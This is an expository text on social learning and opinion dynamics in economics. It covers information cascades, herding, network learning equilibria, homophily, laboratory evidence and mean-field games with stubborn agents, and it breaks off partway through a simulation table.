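*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) sets out the standard model. An option is good or bad with equal probability, and agents decide in turn whether to adopt it. Each decides once, after seeing all earlier decisions and a private signal about the option. An agent gains 1/2 by adopting a good option, loses 1/2 by adopting a bad one and gets nothing by rejecting, so it adopts if the option is more likely to be good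 than bad. Suppose each signal is right with probability 2/3, independently of the others, and an indifferent agent tosses a fair coin.

The first three agents are Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann follows her signal, so her choice reveals it to everyone. If Ann adopts and Bob's signal is also good, he adopts. If Bob's signal is bad, it cancels Ann's and he tosses a coin to decide.

Suppose Ann and Bob both adopt. Carol starts from even odds that the option is good. Ann's choice doubles them, to 2 to 1. Bob would have adopted with probability 5/6 if the option is good and 2/3 if it is bad, so his choice multiplies the odds by 5/4, to 5 to 2. A bad signal would halve the odds to 5 to 4, which still favours adopting, so Carol adopts whatever her signal is. Her choice therefore gives no information about the option, so the fourth agent faces the same odds of 5 to 2 and adopts too, as does everyone after.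 This is an information cascade, a run of choices in which each agent rationally ignores its own evidence and copies its predecessors. In a threshold cascade, by contrast, agents switch because they benefit from agreeing with others.

If Ann and Bob choose differently, their signals must have been opposite. Carol is then in Ann's position, and the process starts again.

If the option is good, Ann and Bob both adopt with probability 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9. They both reject with probability 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9, and they choose differently with the remaining probability, 2/9. The same odds apply to each later pair until a cascade starts:

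| Agents so far | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5/9 (55.6%) | 2/9 (22.2%) | 2/9 (22.2%) |
| 4 | 67.9% | 27.2% | 4.9% |
| 6 | 70.6% | 28.3% | 1.1% |
| No limit | 5/7 (71.4%) | 2/7 (28.6%) | 0 |

An agent who saw nobody else would be right with probability 2/3. Watching predecessors, however many there are, raises this to at most 5/7, because the public evidence stops growing once the cascade starts. If agents could see one another's signals instead, they would eventually become certain of the truth.

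The order of the signals matters as well as their number. If the first two signals are good and the next hundred are bad, everyone adopts, provided Bob and Ann act on their own signals as above.

### Why ignoring one's own signal is an equilibrium

The usual solution concept is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It requires every agent's choice to be optimal given its beliefs in every situation that could arise, and those beliefs to follow from the others' strategies by the rules of probability wherever possible. Carol meets the first requirement because, with a bad signal after two adoptions, she is right with probability 5/9 if she adopts and 4/9 if she rejects.

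She could reject in order to reveal her signal to her successors. That would help them, but her own payoff does not depend on what they do, so she would only lose by it. Bikhchandani and colleagues also specify that if somebody in a cascade deviates, later agents believe what they would have believed if that agent had followed the cascade, so the cascade continues.

The game has infinitely many players, but we can find an equilibrium without a fixed-point theorem, because Ann's best choice depends on nobody else's strategy, Bob's depends only on Ann's, and so on.

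The equilibrium isn't unique, because an indifferent agent does equally well with either choice. If indifferent agents always copy their predecessor, everyone copies Ann and the group is right with probability 2/3. If they always follow their own signals, the first two choices reveal two signals, and the probability of a correct cascade rises to 4/5. If they toss a coin, the probability is 5/7.

A little overconfidence can therefore help a group. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes agents who slightly overrate their own signals. When such an agent would otherwise be indifferent, it acts on its signal and so reveals it to its successors.

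Better information can also make the group less accurate. If Ann's signal is right 70% of the time and everyone else's two-thirds of the time, Bob and everyone after him copy Ann's choice even when their own signals disagree. The group is then right 70% of the time, compared with 71.4% if Ann's signal were only as accurate as the others'. A public announcement that is right 70% of the time has the same effect if it comes before Ann's turn.

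A cascade of a thousand people is as easy to break as a cascade of three, because adopters after the second add no evidence. Suppose somebody publishes a report that the option is bad, and the report, like a private signal, is right with probability 2/3. The public odds that the option is good fall from 5:2 to 5:4. The next agent with a bad signal puts the odds at 5:8 and rejects the option. In a coordination game, by contrast, more adopters make adoption more attractive and harder to reverse.

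### Finer scales of choice

Cascades depend on agents having coarse choices. Suppose the truth is 0 or 1 and an agent can choose any number between them, with a loss equal to the squared distance between its choice and the truth. Its best choice is the probability it assigns to the truth being 1. Every signal changes that probability, so later agents can work out the signal from the choice and no cascade starts.

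When agents have few options, adding one can prevent learning. If agents may choose only 0 or 1, the first agent follows its signal, with an expected loss of 1/3. If 1/2 is also allowed, the first agent chooses it whatever its signal, because the expected loss is only 1/4. Everyone else does the same, so no one learns anything from the others' choices. When signals are right only 51% of the time, this happens even with 49 evenly spaced options, because they are 1/48 apart and 1/2 is still the closest to 0.51.

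Abhijit Banerjee's model, which also appeared in 1992, has wrong cascades even though agents can choose any number from 0 to 1. Only the exact right number earns a payoff. Some agents receive a signal that is either exactly right or pure noise, and they can't tell which. A predecessor's number may be exactly right, but a number close to it almost certainly isn't. Agents therefore copy the number exactly or ignore it, and a wrong number can spread.

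### Signals strong enough to overturn a herd

Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that, with two possible states of the world, the outcome depends on how strong signals can be. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how much any one of them can change the odds. In the example, the limit is a factor of 2. Once the public odds pass the limit in either direction, no signal can reverse them, and everyone follows the public evidence. The public odds therefore stay bounded, and some chance of error always remains.

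Signals are unbounded if arbitrarily strong ones are possible in both directions, however rare. Suppose a signal is a number s between 0 and 1. If its probability density is 1/2 + s when the option is good and 3/2 − s when it is bad, no signal changes the odds that the option is good by more than a factor of 3. If the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s, the signal multiplies the odds by s/(1 − s), which can be arbitrarily large or arbitrarily close to 0.

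With unbounded signals, the agents almost surely end up choosing correctly. The public belief is the probability that an outsider who sees only the choices would assign to the option being good. A belief updated on more and more evidence must converge. If the public belief converged to a value strictly between 0 and 1, each agent would still have some chance of adopting and some chance of rejecting, and these chances would depend on whether the option is good. An endless stream of equally informative choices would then make the outsider certain, which contradicts the assumption. The public belief must therefore converge to certainty, and the probability of becoming certain of a falsehood is zero.

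Under both kinds of signal, everyone eventually makes the same choice, which economists call a herd. A herd need not be a cascade, because with unbounded signals each member might still have received a signal strong enough to make it choose differently. With bounded signals that can take infinitely many values, beliefs may approach the point where signals stop mattering but never reach it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this a limit cascade in their 2021 survey, and it can also settle on the wrong choice.

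Learning can be extremely slow. When the densities are 2s and 2 − 2s and the option is good, the probability that the first n agents all reject it shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. Someone is certain to adopt it eventually, but the average number of agents who reject it first is infinite.

No data could show whether extremely rare and extremely strong signals exist, so the survey treats the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as a matter of modelling convenience. It also notes that the difference disappears if signals cost even a little to obtain, because agents eventually stop paying for them.

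### More than two possible states

With two states and finitely many options, the starting belief does not affect whether wrong herds are possible, as long as agents rule out neither state. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) shows that the starting belief can matter when there are three states.

In one of Chen's examples, investors decide whether to buy a share that is undervalued (state 1), fairly valued (state 2) or overvalued (state 3). Buying earns 1 in state 1 and in state 3, where investors ride a bubble, but loses 1 in state 2. Not buying earns nothing. Each investor's signal is the number of the state plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

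A very low signal is strong evidence for state 1 and a very high signal is strong evidence for state 3, but no signal strongly favours state 2 over both of the others. If investors start with a probability of 1/3 for each state, the signal most favourable to state 2 raises its probability only to about 45%. Buying still has a positive expected payoff, so everyone buys whatever their signal, and if the share is fairly valued, they keep making the wrong choice forever.

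Letting investors also sell a small amount restores learning. This sale earns 2 in state 3 and loses 2 otherwise. A high enough signal now makes an investor sell, so choices never stop carrying information. Chen proves that investors then learn to choose correctly whatever their starting belief.

In another example, with the same three states, two options and a different kind of signal, the long-run public belief depends on the starting belief. The first option is best in states 1 and 3, and the second is best in state 2. If the starting probabilities are 3/14, 8/14 and 3/14, the agents may choose the first option forever, and the public belief then approaches 1/3 for each state. If the starting probabilities are 4/14, 7/14 and 3/14, the same run of choices makes the agents ever more certain of state 1.

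The outcome depends on whether states 1 and 3 start out equally likely. If they do, a run of first-option choices supports both equally, and together they can keep agents from recognising state 2. Otherwise, agents come to favour one of the two and then only have to tell it apart from state 2, which is possible because signals can be strong enough to distinguish any two states. Chen proves that agents learn to choose correctly from almost every starting belief outside the region where a cascade begins immediately. This disproved a conjecture that whenever herding is possible in a two-option model of this kind, it is possible from every starting belief that rules out no state.

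Chen's general condition for learning, escapability, requires that signals can give arbitrarily strong evidence against any given option. If they can't, some starting belief leads to wrong herding. In a stricter failure, an option is wrong in one state and strictly best in another, and signals cannot give arbitrarily strong evidence for the first state over the second. Every starting belief that rules out no state then leads to wrong herding.

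### Choosing again in every round

People often revisit a decision. In *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) give the example of parents who decide every night whether to lay a baby on its back or its stomach. The parents can see what other parents do but get no direct feedback on which position is healthier.

In their model one of two options, 0 or 1, is right, with equal probability. Each agent gets one signal at the start. In every round, without end, all agents choose an option at the same time, knowing their neighbours' past choices. An agent's payoff is

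(1 − λ)(u₀ + λu₁ + λ²u₂ + …)

where uₜ is 1 if its choice in round t is right and 0 otherwise, and λ is the discount factor. Agents never see these payoffs. The game has infinitely many rounds, and it may also have infinitely many players.

An agent's choice now affects what its neighbours do later, and so what it can learn from them. An agent may do better by making a choice that looks wrong today if it can learn more tomorrow as a result. Everyone's best strategy depends on everyone else's, so we can no longer solve the game one agent at a time, as we did with Ann and Bob.

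For finitely many agents, an equilibrium exists by an existing theorem of Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber. The theorem requires payoffs that change continuously with strategies. Discounting ensures this, because two strategies that agree for the first T rounds differ in payoff by at most λᵀ, where λ is the discount factor. For λ = 0.9 and T = 50, this bound is about 0.005.

The theorem does not cover infinitely many agents, so Mossel and colleagues build an equilibrium from finite games:

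1. Pick one agent and keep only the agents within n steps of it. This finite game has an equilibrium.
2. Let n grow, which gives an endless list of equilibria on larger and larger parts of the network.
3. Choose from the list a sequence along which the first agent's strategy converges. From that, choose a sequence along which the second agent's strategy also converges, and continue through all the agents. Taking the first entry of the first sequence, the second of the second and so on gives one sequence along which every agent's strategy converges.

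The last step is to check that the limiting strategies form an equilibrium. Information travels one step per round, so agents more than t steps away cannot affect an agent's payoff in the first t rounds. If an agent could gain by deviating from its limiting strategy, it could also gain by deviating in one of the large finite games, which is impossible because the strategies in that game are in equilibrium.

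The argument works because distant agents matter less and less. In the earlier example of an infinite sequence of agents who want to hold 1 only if finitely many others do, distant agents matter as much as near ones, and there is no equilibrium.

### Why agents agree, and when they are right

Building on work by Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille, Mossel and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium, all agents choose the same options in the long run if a chain of observation leads from every agent to every other. Intuitively, if Ann observes Bob, she can copy him, so in the long run she is right at least as often as he is. If she kept choosing differently because she had strictly better evidence, she would be right more often than he is. But a chain of observation also leads from Bob back to Ann, and nobody along it can be right less often than the next person. All are therefore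 right equally often, so no agent can have a lasting strict preference for an option that its neighbour rejects.

The remaining difficulty is ties, where agents are indifferent between choices. Mossel and colleagues assume that signals vary continuously, so that no particular strength of evidence has positive probability. They show that agents then share the same long-run choices even if they end up indifferent, but the result does not rule out that all agents switch back and forth forever.

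Agreement doesn't make agents right. For that the network has to satisfy two further conditions:

- no agent observes more than d others
- whenever one agent observes another, a chain of at most L observations leads back from the second to the first

Mossel and colleagues call such networks egalitarian. On an infinite egalitarian network, all agents learn the truth with probability one in every equilibrium. On a finite one, this probability approaches one as the network grows, for any fixed d and L. This holds even with bounded signals, although in the one-choice model such signals leave a lasting chance of error.

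Suppose agents on an endless square grid each observe their four neighbours and all use the same strategy. After some large number of rounds T, any given agent has almost certainly settled on its long-run choice. Two agents more than 2T steps apart have no information in common by then, so once we fix which option is right, their choices are independent. Yet they almost always agree, since all agents agree in the long run. If two independent choices with the same probabilities agree 98% of the time, each agent must choose one particular option about 99% of the time. So whichever option is right, the agents' long-run choice is nearly certain.

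Agents could be nearly certain and still wrong, but each can do at least as well as by following its own signal, which is right, say, two-thirds of the time. If agents are almost always right or almost always wrong in each of two equally likely states, their average accuracy is close to 0, 1/2 or 1. Since it must be at least two-thirds, it must be close to 1.

On other egalitarian networks, agents are not all in the same position. Because of the limits d and L, the network around any agent looks approximately like one of finitely many patterns. Mossel and colleagues use this to show that some agents can collect as many nearly independent estimates of the truth as they like. Their method doesn't show how large a finite network must be or how long learning takes.

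### The royal family and the mad king

Two examples show what can go wrong when a network breaks one of the conditions. In the royal family example, a fixed number of royals all observe one another. The public stand in a long line, and each of them observes their neighbours and every royal. One royal observes one member of the public. Nobody observes too many others, but the chain of observation from a royal back to someone far down the line is very long.

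In the equilibrium that Mossel and colleagues construct, everyone follows their own signal in the first round. If all the royals choose the same option, their agreement outweighs anything a member of the public knows, and everyone copies them from then on. If there are ten royals and each one's signal is wrong with probability 1/4, the probability that all ten are wrong is about one in a million. This probability does not fall as the public grows, even though the public's combined signals would reveal the truth.

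In the mad king's network, observation always runs both ways, but the king observes an unlimited number of people. The people are connected only to the king. The king is also connected to a small court and to a regent, who is connected to a much larger bureaucracy. One equilibrium goes as follows:

| Round | Regent | King | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | follows own signal | follows own signal | choose 0, whatever their signals |
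| 1 | uses the bureaucracy's choices | uses the court's choices | choose 0 again |
| 2 | keeps the same choice | copies the regent | copy the king's round 1 choice |
| Later | keeps the same choice | keeps the same choice | copy the king |

The people obey because of a threat. If anyone chooses 1 in round 0 or 1, the king chooses 1 forever, and the people lose their only source of information. If they obey, they get the court's evidence and then the bureaucracy's, which is much better than their own. For people who are patient enough, this is worth giving up two rounds. Their signals never reach the king, however many people there are, so the bureaucracy's chance of error remains.

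Short-sighted people have no reason to obey, so they follow their signals in round 0. The king sees all their choices, and in a large population everyone learns the truth with high probability. The group therefore learns less when people are patient.

This finding is weaker than the result about egalitarian networks, which covers every Nash equilibrium, including all the perfect Bayesian ones. The mad king's strategy is part of a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium can include a threat that the king would not want to carry out if someone defied him. Mossel and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that this equilibrium is also perfect Bayesian, but they suspect that the king would not want to carry out his threat.

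### Computing equilibria from beliefs

*Decentralized Bayesian learning in dynamic games* (Vasal and Anastasopoulos, 2016) gives a method for computing equilibria in games with finitely many players and rounds. Each player has a private characteristic, receives new noisy evidence about it in every round, and sees everyone's past actions.

They look for equilibria in which a player's strategy depends on the past only through what the player believes about itself and what everyone publicly believes about everyone. They work backwards from the last round and, for each possible public belief, look for strategies that satisfy a fixed-point equation. Each strategy must be optimal when others interpret the player's actions by assuming the player follows that strategy. A forward pass from the actual initial beliefs then gives what the players do. These strategies respond to what others do, unlike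 the paths fixed in advance in the differential games described earlier.

The method finds an equilibrium only if the equation has a solution in every round. Vasal and Anastasopoulos do not prove that a solution always exists, though they note that one does in some special cases.

In their main example, members of a team repeatedly decide whether to invest in the team. Each member's talent is worth +1 or −1, and investing pays

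w × (own talent) + (1 − w) × (average talent of the others)

Let ξ be the average probability that the public belief assigns to the other members' being talented. Suppose w = 1/4. If ξ is at least 2/3 for every member, even a member who is sure of having no talent should invest. If ξ is at most 1/3 for every member, even a member who is sure of having talent should not. In either case, actions no longer reveal anything, so members' estimates of one another stop changing. Each member still eventually learns its own talent, but the team never combines this knowledge. If w is more than 1/2, neither case can arise, because a member's own talent then counts for more than everyone else's together.

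### Learning from people like oneself

People mostly have friends who resemble them, which is called homophily. Whether this helps them learn depends on how many friends they have, according to *Social Learning with Endogenous Information and the Countervailing Effects of Homophily* (Aybas and Jackson, 2026).

In one model, each generation chooses between a safe option and a risky one, such as going to university. The risky option has a benefit of 1 or 0, the same for everyone. Some agents can take it for free and always do, while others face a cost. Agents see what their friends in the previous generation chose, what it cost them and whether it was worth it. Only friends who faced a cost provide useful evidence, because taking the risky option for free never leaves anyone worse off.

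There are two groups, the greens and the blues. Suppose the benefit is in fact 1. Blues who face a cost take the risky option anyway, while greens who face a cost take it only after seeing that it paid off for a friend who also faced one. Say 60% of greens and 30% of blues face a cost. If each green has d friends, a share h of them green on average, the long-run share g of these cautious greens who take the risky option solves

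g = 1 − (1 − [0.6hg + 0.3(1 − h)])ᵈ

The expression in square brackets is the probability that a given friend provides the evidence. A steady state is a fixed point of this equation. Its stable solutions are:

| Friends per green | All friends blue | Half of friends green | All friends green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 21% | 0% |
| 2 | 51% | 52% | 56% |
| 4 | 76% | 88% | 97% |

When greens have one friend each, they do best to look outside their own group. Otherwise, they all end up with the safe option. With two or more friends each, homophily helps. Green friends are twice as likely as blue friends to face a cost, so they are the better source of evidence once more than half of the cautious greens take the risk.

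Aybas and Jackson call the bad outcome sample herding. The greens stay with the safe option because they never see other greens try the risky one, not because they ignore private evidence, as Carol did. When each green has at least two friends, all of them green, the state in which no cautious green takes the risk is still a fixed point, but an unstable one. Temporary subsidies for greens who take the risky option can therefore have a lasting effect, and connections to blues are most useful early on.

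These results depend on agents producing the evidence through their own choices. In a 2016 model where agents receive their evidence from outside, Ilan Lobel and Evan Sadler found the opposite, that homophily is more useful in sparse networks than in dense ones.

### Can people reason like this?

Carol's reasoning is easy to follow, but agents in the repeated game must do much more. They know the whole network, work out what every choice implies about signals many steps away, and plan for an endless future. Mossel and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic and offer their results as benchmarks instead of predictions. On that reading, the theorem describes what a network makes possible for ideal reasoners, and people on the same network may not achieve it.

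Vasal and Anastasopoulos concede that people are likely to use simpler rules, but they argue that firms and governments have the resources for the computation. They add that their framework can represent limited reasoning by restricting the information that strategies may depend on. However, the framework does not determine which restriction fits people.

Laboratory tests of the one-choice model have had mixed results. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt had participants guess in turn which of two urns a ball came from. Each participant saw a private draw as a signal and was paid for a correct guess. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the early guesses made it rational to ignore one's own draw. In 2010 Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments and examined the situations in which participants would have earned more by following others against their own signal. Participants earned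 only 53% of the possible payoff in those situations, little more than by choosing at random, because they gave their own signals too much weight.

Like the overconfident agents, people who rely too much on their own signals reveal more to those who come after them. Cascades in real groups may therefore start later than the model predicts and be right more often.

Experienced people can also copy mistakes. The 2021 survey cites field experiments in which financial professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed others' incorrect choices over their own signals. It also cites a study in which researchers ran several separate copies of an online music market and let people see what earlier visitors had downloaded. A song's popularity in one copy was only weakly related to its popularity in another. This fits the model's prediction that a few early choices can decide the outcome, though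 a taste for popular songs would have a similar effect.

Simpler rules may better describe how people behave when they communicate repeatedly on a network. Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri tested this with 665 people in 19 villages in the Indian state of Karnataka, who exchanged information to work out an unknown fact. DeGroot's averaging rule described their behaviour significantly better than Bayesian reasoning.

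## Games with infinitely many agents

An infinite population is always an approximation, but it can be simpler to model than a large finite one. Describing a million agents takes a list of a million opinions, and each agent's move slightly changes the others' costs. In an infinite population, a single curve showing how opinions are distributed can replace the list. Random shocks to individuals average out, and one agent's effect on the average vanishes.

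An infinite game can fail to approximate large finite ones. It may have no equilibrium even though every finite version has one, as with an infinite sequence of agents who each want to hold opinion 1 only if finitely many others do. It may have equilibria that no finite version has. It may also lack equilibria that exist in finite populations of any size, because those equilibria depend on others noticing what a single agent does.

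Whether a single agent can affect others depends on the kind of infinity. A population is countable if we can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. In an infinite countable network, such as the learning networks and contagion grids of earlier sections, each agent can still affect its neighbours. A continuum has one agent for each number between 0 and 1. Agents there respond only to shares of the population, so a single agent, whose share is zero, has no effect on the others.

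### Averaging on an endless network

For the quadratic opinion game on a finite network, showing that the equilibrium equations have at most one solution was enough to prove that they have exactly one. With infinitely many equations, this no longer guarantees that a solution exists, but the contraction argument proves that one does.

Suppose opinions lie between 0 and 1 and no agent gives others a total weight of more than D. A round of best responses is then still a contraction, multiplying the gap between any two profiles by at most D/(1 + D). If the agents keep best-responding, the changes from round to round die out and their opinions converge to an equilibrium. This equilibrium is unique, because a round of best responses would bring two different equilibria closer together, yet it must leave each of them unchanged.

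Without the limit on weights, uniqueness can fail. Consider an endless chain in which each agent listens only to the next one, agent k has weight 2ᵏ, and every intrinsic opinion is 0. Everyone expressing 0 is an equilibrium, but there is another in which successive agents express 0.4, 0.6, 0.75, 0.84 and so on, rising towards about 0.95. Agent 1 can express any opinion from 0 up to about 0.42 in some equilibrium. These extra equilibria disappear if we cut the chain anywhere, because the last agent then has nobody to listen to and expresses 0, so everyone before it does too.

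*Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2026) extends the contraction argument to a much wider class of games. A player's action may be a single number or a random path over a fixed period. The player's payoff depends on that action, the average action of its neighbours and a private source of noise. Each player has finitely many neighbours, but there need not be one upper limit that holds for all players.

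Their main condition is that ρ = ℓ/γ is less than 1, where γ is the least curvature of the payoff in the player's own action and ℓ is the most that the payoff's slope in that action can change per unit change in the neighbours' average. If this holds and the players' action sets meet mild conditions, the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium on any such network, finite or infinite. When each agent in the averaging game splits a total weight of D equally among its neighbours, ρ is D/(1 + D), the same contraction factor as before.

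The equilibrium is also local. If no action is larger than M, we can work out an agent's equilibrium action from the agents within k steps, with an error of at most 2Mρᵏ. On an endless line where neighbours give each other weight 1, ρ is 2/3, and this bound is below 0.01 once we include everyone within 14 steps. The true error falls faster, so five steps are enough. An agent's equilibrium opinion puts 45% of the weight on its own intrinsic opinion, 17% on that of each neighbour, and 6.5% on that of each agent two steps away.

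Neuman and Tuschmann also prove that if the players' noise is independent, the correlation between their actions decays exponentially with distance. If a sequence of finite networks looks more and more like an infinite one from a typical player's position, the equilibria of the finite games converge to that of the infinite game. So in these games the infinite network approximates a large one well. The condition ρ < 1 excludes pure conformity, where every consensus is an equilibrium.

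### Friends and enemies on an infinite grid

De Santis and Marinelli (2005), in *Stochastic games with infinitely many interacting agents*, place an agent at every point of an infinite square grid. Each agent is linked to the eight around it and possibly to finitely many distant ones. It regards each of them as a friend or an enemy, and two linked agents need not regard each other the same way. At random times an agent chooses one of two opinions. It gains if agreeing friends and disagreeing enemies outnumber disagreeing friends and agreeing enemies, and loses if they are outnumbered.

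The agents don't know whom they have links to, or who is a friend. They see only the opinions in a square around them and whether they gained or lost. De Santis and Marinelli give a strategy that eventually ends all losses:

1. When the pattern of opinions in the square is new, choose an opinion and record the pattern, the choice and the result.
2. When a pattern returns, repeat the recorded choice, or make the opposite one if it led to a loss.
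3. If this leads to a loss, someone outside the square must matter, so enlarge the square.

The square stops growing once it contains all the agent's links, if not earlier. A finite square has finitely many patterns, so whatever the other agents do, new patterns eventually stop appearing and the agent stops losing. But the agent never knows when it has reached that point, and the wait could be extremely long. A square of seven by seven agents already has about 560 trillion possible patterns.

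Opinions can keep changing even after agents stop losing. Suppose two agents are linked, their other links cancel out, and A regards B as a friend while B regards A as an enemy. A is then a conformist and B a contrarian, so they keep changing their opinions forever, even though each gains every time it chooses one.

De Santis and Marinelli prove that if feelings are mutual and everyone uses the strategy, each agent changes its opinion only finitely many times. Once an agent and everyone it links to have stopped changing their opinions, the agent's opinion must be a best response, since otherwise it would lose the next time it woke up. The opinions therefore converge to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

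The proof uses a potential function, averaged per agent because its total over an infinite grid is infinite. Mistakes made while learning raise this average by a limited amount. After that, every change of opinion lowers the potential by at least 1. Since the average cannot fall below a fixed level, the average number of changes per agent must be finite. Such averages make sense only if distant parts of the grid are almost independent, so the proof also requires long links to be rare. The probability of a link between two agents a distance d apart may be at most a constant divided by d⁹.

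### A continuum of players

*Equilibria of nonatomic anonymous games* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Schmeidler, 2020) returns to a theorem that Schmeidler published in 1973. The theorem concerns games with one player for each number between 0 and 1 and a finite list of options. Each player's payoff depends on their own choice and on the share of the population making each choice. The paper's standard example is commuters choosing a bridge into the city. Schmeidler proved that such a game has a pure Nash equilibrium if payoffs change continuously with the shares.

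A game with finitely many agents may have no pure equilibrium, however many agents there are. Suppose equal numbers of conformists and contrarians choose between 0 and 1. A conformist's payoff is the share of the other agents who choose the same, and a contrarian's is the share who choose differently. If more than half chose the same option in equilibrium, every conformist would want that option and every contrarian the other, so exactly half would choose each. But an even split is not an equilibrium either, because each conformist then has one more agent on the other side than on its own and gains by switching.

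In a continuum, adding or removing one agent makes no difference, and an even split is an equilibrium. The continuum game also approximates the finite game well. With 1,000 agents of each type, no agent can gain more than 1/1,999 by leaving an even split.

An equilibrium exists by Kakutani's theorem. For any guess at the shares, best responses could produce a set of possible shares. This set is convex even if no one randomises, because when a group of players is indifferent between two options, any fraction of it may choose either. The theorem then gives shares that can be reproduced by best responses to them.

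Lloyd Shapley pointed out a weakness in Schmeidler's model. The model defines shares only for well-behaved sets of players, which forces players with nearby numbers to choose mostly alike, although they are supposed to decide independently. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues respond by giving every set of players a weight. For example, we can number the players 1, 2, 3 and so on and measure a group by its long-run frequency, so that the even-numbered players have weight 1/2.

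A game with infinitely many players may have no equilibrium. Suppose player k gets nothing if it chooses option 0, and 1/k minus the share of players choosing option 1 if it chooses option 1. If that share is positive, only finitely many players prefer option 1, so the share would have to be zero. If the share is zero, every player prefers option 1, so the share would have to be one. With a million players, an equilibrium exists. The first thousand choose option 1, the rest choose option 0, and nobody gains by switching.

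Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that approximate equilibria always exist in these games. Here, if the first 100 players and every hundredth player after them choose option 1, nobody can gain more than 0.01 by switching.

### Mean-field games

Schmeidler's players choose once. In a mean-field game, a type of model introduced by Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions, a continuum of players move over time, each responding to a distribution of opinions that is itself changing. Two coupled equations describe the game:

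- The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation takes the future path of the distribution as given. Working backwards from the end, it gives the lowest cost a player can expect from each opinion at each moment, and so how fast the player should move.
- The Fokker–Planck–Kolmogorov equation takes those speeds as given. Working forwards from the start, it gives the resulting path of the distribution, including the effect of random shocks.

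In equilibrium, the path of distributions that goes into the first equation is the same as the one that comes out of the second. This path is a fixed point of a map on paths of distributions rather than on opinion profiles. One way to look for it is to solve the equations in turn until the path stops changing.

Lasry and Lions also gave a condition under which one can expect only one equilibrium, however long the game. Let F(x, m) be the cost of holding opinion x when the distribution is m. For any two distributions m₁ and m₂, the condition requires

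sum over all x of (F(x, m₁) − F(x, m₂)) × (m₁(x) − m₂(x)) ≥ 0

so costs must tend to rise where the population grows. If the cost is the share of people at one's own opinion, the sum is a sum of squares and the condition holds. If the cost is the squared distance from the average opinion, the sum is −2 times the squared difference between the two averages, so the condition fails. Games in which people like company therefore usually violate it. They can still have a unique equilibrium, but in general we can count on that only if the game is short.

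### Stubborn agents in a mean field

*Opinion dynamics and stubbornness through mean-field games* (Stella, Bagagiolo and colleagues, 2013) studies a large population and one stubborn agent. Each member of the population incurs a penalty for its distance from the average opinion and for the effort of changing its mind. The stubborn agent tries to pull everyone towards its own opinion, 0. In equilibrium, every member drifts towards both the average and 0, so the average approaches 0 exponentially.

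With finitely many members, random shocks keep the average from settling exactly at 0. Its typical distance from 0 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, because the average of n independent shocks shrinks at that rate. Stella and colleagues say that the average ends up within a distance proportional to 1/n, which is too small. In one of their simulated settings, with 1,000 members, their formula gives about 0.00003, but the typical distance should be about 0.0009.

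Bauso, Pesenti and Tolotti, in *Opinion Dynamics and Stubbornness via Multi-Population Mean-Field Games*, allow several populations with different degrees of stubbornness α, from 0 to 1. An agent with opinion x that changes its opinion at speed u receives, at each moment,

(1 − α)(ν₁ ln m₁(x) + … + νₙ ln mₙ(x)) − α(x − μ)² − βu²

Here mⱼ(x) measures how common opinion x is in population j, νⱼ is the weight the agent gives to that population, μ is the initial average of the agent's own population and β is the penalty for moving. If the opinions in each population follow a bell curve, the logarithm of mⱼ(x) depends on x only through its squared distance from that population's average. The game then resembles the quadratic one, except that a population with tightly bunched opinions attracts the agent more strongly.

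The coupled equations are usually impractical to solve, so Bauso and colleagues assume that agents are myopic, treating the current distribution as permanent. Each agent then moves towards a weighted average of the populations' current averages and its own population's initial average. The agents' forecasts are wrong until the distributions stop changing, so their behaviour is a mean-field equilibrium only from then on.

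Suppose every population listens, directly or through others, to every other, and the spread of opinions within each population has already settled. If no population is stubborn, their averages converge to a consensus. If exactly one is stubborn, even slightly, every population's average converges to the stubborn one's initial average. If two are stubborn and start from different averages, they can never agree. For example, if two populations start with averages of 0 and 1, and each gives the other's average as much weight as its own initial average, their averages settle at 1/3 and 2/3, just like A and B.

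Stubbornness also keeps opinions within a population from drifting apart. If nobody is stubborn and the total weight given to other opinions is 1, random shocks of size ξ make the spread of opinions grow without limit unless βξ²r is less than 1, where r is the rate at which agents discount the future. In populations with the same stubbornness and noise, any stubbornness keeps the spread finite.

### Clusters of people who like company

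Graber, Matter and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster Formation in Iterated Mean Field Games*, strip the mean-field game down to a single move. A player at x chooses a new opinion y to minimise

(x − y)²/(2t) + (the average of φ(y − z) over the final opinions z of the population)

The first term is the cost of moving in a game of length t. The function φ is negative near 0, lowest at 0 and zero beyond a distance R. Other players therefore lower a player's cost only if their opinions are within R of that player's, and players never repel each other.

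If t is small enough, the map from an expected final distribution to the one that results from best responses is a contraction, so the equilibrium is unique. Graber and colleagues then repeat the game, starting each round from the distribution the last one produced. This represents people who make many small strategic decisions without looking far ahead.

For finitely many players, they prove that a profile is a fixed point of the repeated game exactly when every two players either agree or have opinions at least R apart. The proof works like the one for bounded confidence, starting from the player with the lowest opinion.

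If the clusters are more than R apart, they are also stable. After a small disturbance, the members of each cluster come back together at the average of their disturbed opinions. The theorem covers only profiles that start near a fixed point, so Graber and colleagues use simulations to see what happens from elsewhere. They placed 1,000 evenly spaced points on a scale from about −5 to 5, with R = 1, and gave the points weights according to four different distributions:

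| Initial distribution | Final clusters | Share in each cluster | Rounds until the last one formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0, ±1.83, ±3.82 | 18.8%, 20.1%, 20.5% | 1,508 |
| Semicircle | ±1.04, ±3.16 | 30.0%, 19.9% | 1,535 |
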